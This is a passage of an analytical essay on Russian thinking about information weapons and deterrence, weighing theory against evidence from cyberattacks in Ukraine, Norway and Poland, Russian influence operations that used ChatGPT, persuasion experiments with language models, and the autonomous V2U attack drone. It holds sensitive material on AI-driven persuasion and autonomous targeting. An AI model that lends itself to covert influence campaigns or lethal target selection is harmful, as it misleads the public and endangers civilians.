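Vokin and Makarov note that ballistic missiles can reach any part of the world but are best suited to fixed targets with known coordinates, and that missile defenses can calculate the missiles' paths. They would give the missile a winged carrier with AI that recognizes targets, chooses among them and changes course in flight. It could then pursue mobile targets and would be harder to intercept. Instead of a bomb, it might deliver combat robots that carry out further reconnaissance or lay mines.

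Vokin and Makarov claim that such weapons could be effective enough to make nuclear use unnecessary, and call them a means of "warning, preemption, deterrence and retaliation." They go further than Sterlin and his coauthors, who wrote about weapons that Russia already had or was acquiring, by outlining a class of weapons that Russia would still have to create. Their proposal fits both readings of nonnuclear deterrence, because the guidance system is an information weapon by the broad Russian definition, while the weapon as a whole is a more capable long-range missile.

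Major General V. M. Burenok, who heads the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences, has worked on both deterrence and AI. He earlier led research on using precision strikes to manage escalation. *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare* (Fink, 2021) reviews his April 2021 article on AI. Burenok complains that Russian writers apply the term "AI" to simple automation. He holds that an AI system must be able to learn, adapt and make decisions from incomplete information in changing situations.

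Burenok lists nine military uses for AI, and deterrence is not among them. Two come close to Thomas's subject. One is cyber operations, which include attacking an adversary and finding weaknesses in one's own networks. The other is information warfare with propaganda and bots. The rest include reconnaissance, robotics, logistics and forecasting. Burenok expects AI to be easier to build for individual weapons than for commanding troops, because combat situations do not repeat and no set of algorithms can cover them all. Automation in command therefore only prepares information for a commander's decision. Like Kokoshin, he worries about control, and he warns that humanity takes "a very risky path" if it lets any system plan its own behavior and change its own algorithms.

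Russian writers have since connected AI with deterrence more often. Puranen and Kukkola studied military and foreign policy journals from 2014 to October 2024 and identified seven assumptions that Russian authors share about military AI. The sixth is that AI affects strategic deterrence through nuclear command, early warning, missile defense, precision weapons and cyber warfare. Russian authors see AI as a tool of deterrence, but they also fear it could undermine nuclear deterrence by making disarming strikes or attacks on a country's leadership feasible.

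Thomas's inference from Kokoshin therefore anticipated a real trend, although these authors mostly fit AI into older ideas about information superiority and nuclear stability. Puranen and Kukkola find that Russian authors, compared with Chinese ones, see AI more as a threat than an opportunity, and as a new capability rather than a transformation of war. The war in Ukraine has also given Russian strategists a more immediate problem. Jonsson (2026) writes in *A new face of war* that one of their priorities is to break the deadlock at the front, and that they look to AI and drones to make maneuver possible again.

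## What the weapons have achieved in practice

Thomas argues mainly that Russian theorists consider information weapons strategic. He offers little evidence that the weapons have strategic effects, and the theorists may be wrong about what the weapons can do. The best evidence so far comes from Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, about two years after he published, because it was a major war against a country whose networks Russian hackers had attacked for years.

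### Cyber operations in Ukraine

Russia's opening moves followed the theory fairly closely. *Russian cyber and information warfare in practice* (Giles, 2023) describes a spike in destructive cyberattacks in January and February 2022. Immediately before the invasion on February 24, hackers attacked the KA-SAT satellite network of the American company Viasat to suppress Ukrainian government and military communications. Conventional and electronic warfare attacks followed, also meant to blind Ukrainian forces. Russian troops arrived with the names, telephone numbers and addresses of officials, activists and journalists to arrest. Giles considers these arrests the clearest evidence that Russia had prepared its information operations in advance.

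Russia's cyberattacks did not take the Ukrainian state offline. Giles cites Google's finding that they did less damage than earlier Russian cyber campaigns against Ukraine and wasted access to networks that hackers had gained months before. Russian units then turned to methods that needed less planning, flooding websites with traffic and using simpler "wipers," programs that erase data. Ukraine had spent eight years studying Russian methods, and it moved important data and services out of reach. Google extended its protection against traffic floods to about 2,300 Ukrainian sites, so attacks that would have overwhelmed a site on its own had little effect.

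In the autumn of 2022, Russia attacked Ukraine's power system with missiles. Giles concludes that cyber operations matter less once a high-intensity war begins, because a state no longer has to avoid simpler and more direct weapons. Cyber operations are potentially most useful in peacetime, when firing a missile is not an option. This fits the precision-strike reading of Russian deterrence better than it fits Thomas's.

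Ukraine's secrecy may hide some Russian successes. For example, Ukraine's Turkish-made Bayraktar TB-2 drones were valuable early in the war but later almost disappeared from the battlefield. Google credits Russian hackers, who spied on the manufacturer and helped Russian forces learn to disable the drones. Giles notes that the cause could also be better Russian air defenses or information from Mali's Russia-friendly government, which had received the same drones. Even if Google is right, the hackers helped to defeat one type of drone, which is far short of paralyzing an army.

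### Why the attacks fell short

Wilde (2022), in *Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, looks for an explanation in three decades of Russian military theory, the same kind of writing that Thomas reads. He cites Thomas several times, including the 2020 article, which he cites when he warns that Moscow may have overestimated the strategic value of information warfare. He offers three hypotheses:

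- **An immature force.** Russia set up its Information Operations Troops only around 2014 or 2015, and its defense minister first confirmed their existence in 2017. They seem to have focused more on counterpropaganda than on offensive cyber operations.
- **Hackers in the wrong agencies.** Russia's best hackers work for the FSB, its security service, and the GRU, its military intelligence agency. The two are rivals, and their hackers specialize in espionage and subversion rather than in supporting an army. The FSB may also have been reluctant to damage infrastructure that Russia would need during an occupation.
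- **A botched opening.** The invasion plan was secretive and badly executed, and this spoiled the initial period of war, when Russian theorists expect information weapons to matter most.

A better organized force with a better plan might overcome all three problems, so Wilde's hypotheses explain why Russia did poorly in 2022 but do not show that information weapons cannot be strategic. He also sees a deeper conflict in Russian thinking between the theorists' view of information warfare as a struggle that never ends and the needs of an army on the move, which requires a particular system to fail at a particular hour. Intelligence agencies can spend years studying a target's network for the unending struggle, but they cannot easily pass that knowledge to a military unit.

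Wilde also raises the possibility that Ukraine had simply become good at defending itself, and Giles gives this more weight. He finds that Russia attempted exactly the kinds of cyber and information attack it had been practicing, so its lack of early success did not come from a failure to follow doctrine. Explaining that lack of success by Ukraine's defense is more damaging to Russian theory, because other countries can prepare too. However, Ukraine had unusual advantages, since its defenders knew Russia's language and methods and private companies gave them a great deal of free or subsidized help.

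Giles also doubts that Ukraine is a good test case. Russian planners expected to take over the country quickly and held back some attacks on infrastructure they hoped to use. They might act differently against a country they only wanted to punish.

### Whether Russia is holding its best weapons back

Defenders of the strategic claim could argue, as Recorded Future does, that Russia is saving its strongest attacks for a larger war. Russia's military doctrine has four categories of conflict, and the highest is "large-scale war," in which Russia would use all its capabilities, including strategic weapons. The company judges that Russia would very likely reserve "strategic information attacks" for that category. These attacks would aim to force the opponent to negotiate by doing lasting damage to power, communications or finance, or by causing a political collapse. Russia does not officially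 regard the invasion of Ukraine as a war, so by this reasoning the weak results there are little evidence of what Russia could do to NATO.

The Russian evidence for this is thin. Recorded Future acknowledges that no public Russian document specifically addresses such attacks. It infers them partly from Russia's military and information security doctrines, but the passage it quotes from the latter is about how Russia's adversaries supposedly destabilize countries around the world. It also relies on SODCIT, which was mainly a plan for missile strikes, and on Viktor Suvorov, a GRU defector whose 1980s account of Soviet targeting does not mention cyber weapons. For psychological attacks, it cites a 2024 analysis by the Russian International Affairs Council, a think tank with links to the Kremlin, on how deepfakes of national leaders could cause chaos. These sources suggest what Russia might attempt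 in a major war, but they do not show that it has stronger malware in reserve. Recorded Future also has a commercial interest in the threat, because it recommends its own product in the report.

Giles leaves open whether Russia could do more with these weapons than it has done in Ukraine. Some senior Western officials believe it could, and Microsoft observed in June 2022 that Russia had been careful to keep its wiper malware inside Ukrainian networks. Giles complains that both sides of the debate argue with great conviction and very little verifiable data.

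Malware is also harder to store than missiles, because defenders can close the security gap it depends on at any time. In the spring of 2022, Western governments published warnings about two tools, Industroyer2 and Pipedream, that seemed designed to disrupt power grids and industrial equipment. Wilde thinks the warnings may have neutralized both. To have such tools ready for a war that might never happen, Russia would have to keep replacing them and renewing its access to networks, perhaps for decades.

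Recorded Future found that, as of October 2024, no Russian cyberattack had had a strategic effect such as a long-term outage in part of a power grid. Two later attacks elsewhere in Europe also had no such effect. In one of them, in April 2025, hackers opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, Norway, releasing water for about four hours without injuring anyone. The head of Norway's security service blamed pro-Russian hackers.

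The other attack, in Poland on December 29, 2025, was more serious. According to CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. They cut communications between the farms and the grid operator, but the farms kept generating electricity and the plant kept supplying heat. CERT Polska linked the attack to a group that other researchers associate with the FSB, while the security company ESET suspected Sandworm, a GRU group.

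The Polish case counts against a strict version of the reserve argument. The attackers used destructive malware against the energy system of a NATO member in winter, without a large-scale war. They may still have held back better tools, but if they were trying to cut off the heat, restraint does not explain why it stayed on.

### Influence campaigns

Russia's psychological operations also failed to make Ukraine give up. Wilde thinks even the most cunning information operation is unlikely to make a government, an army and a population surrender, however firmly Moscow has adopted this as a goal.

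Giles argues that Russia has nevertheless not lost the information war at the strategic level, where it works over decades. He sees results in Western governments' fear of escalation, which has limited weapons deliveries to Ukraine, and in false ideas about Ukraine that weaken economic and political support for it. Limiting deliveries would be a strategic effect, since those weapons matter to the course of the war. But it is hard to tell how much of this Russian messages caused. Western leaders had their own reasons to fear a war with a nuclear power, and some of the threats that worried them concerned nuclear weapons rather than information.

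In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed a more recent Russian campaign, named "Dark Clark," in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, and some of their work seemed intended to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. They ran a fake research center and hired local people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. They used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of their false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

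The campaign's farthest-reaching success relied little on AI. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during World War II. A Peruvian outlet reported one event, and a Polish outlet picked up the story. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera. OpenAI considered this the widest-reaching influence operation it had found because a politician responded publicly.

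This is a modest result for a weapon that supposedly can destabilize a state. One politician made a suggestion on a subject that already divided Poles and Ukrainians. The operators' accounts of their success are also unreliable. They used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and OpenAI found that they sometimes took credit for events they had not caused. Officials in Moscow who read such reports could easily overestimate the power of information weapons.

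AI made the work easier but didn't change it much. Fake material produced with AI was a minority of the workload, and OpenAI said the operation closely resembled complex influence operations from before AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes another set of Russian accounts, which promoted a self-described "expert community" called the International Burke Institute. Both operations used ChatGPT to support an organization that looked independent.

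### What persuasion experiments can show

A chatbot that argues with each user individually would be a different kind of weapon. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested such chatbots on British political issues. The researchers told language models which stance to promote and asked participants before and after the conversation how far they agreed with political statements. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion about 3 percentage points, or 41 percent, more than a fixed message by the same model. Between 36 and 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

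In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models were far more persuasive when researchers explicitly told them to argue for a side, while their ordinary answers had no measurable effect. The pooled effect was about 3.5 percentage points. The paper cites research in which campaign advertisements moved vote choice by 0.7 points.

A state could give a chatbot such instructions, but it would struggle to reproduce the conditions of an experiment. It would have to get large numbers of people to talk to its chatbot about the right subject, and they might be less receptive if they knew Russia was behind it. But people might be easier to influence on a subject they know little about, such as a distant war.

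State campaigns also work in ways that these experiments did not test. The operators in Latin America forged documents, which can change what people think has happened without any argument about policy. They also reached a politician through news outlets, which can matter even if average public opinion stays the same. Even a small shift in average opinion could decide a very close election.

### Artificial intelligence in Russian weapons

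Russia has put AI to more use on the battlefield, mainly to analyze data. A US Army paper, *Russia Benefitting in Ukraine War From AI Collaboration With U.S. Adversaries* (2025), lists AI-enabled attack drones, reconnaissance platforms, automated targeting tools and electronic warfare equipment. Abroad, Russian networks use language models and deepfakes to spread disinformation. The paper calls Russia's deployment of AI-enabled weapons "varied, but insufficient" and attributes the shortfall to sanctions, the departure of technical workers and a military culture that resists ideas from lower ranks.

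Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, describes a more significant advance. She concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous weapon in combat, an attack drone called the V2U. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found no equipment for an operator to control them, but found a computer powerful enough to run AI software. The drones have flown through jamming, selected their own targets and apparently used visual markings to coordinate in groups. They have also killed or injured civilians, and Russia has continued to deploy them.

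The V2U does on a small scale what Vokin and Makarov wanted from their "distance cybernetic weapons," since it can find and choose its own targets. It also counts as an information weapon under the broad Russian definition. But Bondar describes the result as independence "at the tactical edge," not a breakthrough in AI. A drone that can ignore jamming is an advantage at the front, though it does not disable a state.

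Russia also depends on foreign technology for these systems. Bondar reports that Russian developers adapt open-weight models, which anyone can download, from Western and Chinese companies. Of the 705 AI-related components she counted in Russian drones, more than half came from companies headquartered in the United States and less than 9 percent from Chinese companies. The US Army paper instead stresses Russia's reliance on China. The two accounts may be compatible, because Bondar classifies parts by manufacturer, and a Chinese trader can sell an American chip.

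Wilde describes the need for skilled labor as one of the limits on cyberattacks, and better drones do not remove that need. Breaking into enough systems for a strategic effect, and keeping that access, takes many skilled people, and only the largest intelligence agencies have enough of them. The US Army paper reports that many IT professionals have left Russia. AI might eventually do some of their work, but the Russian uses of AI that the paper lists do not include breaking into networks.
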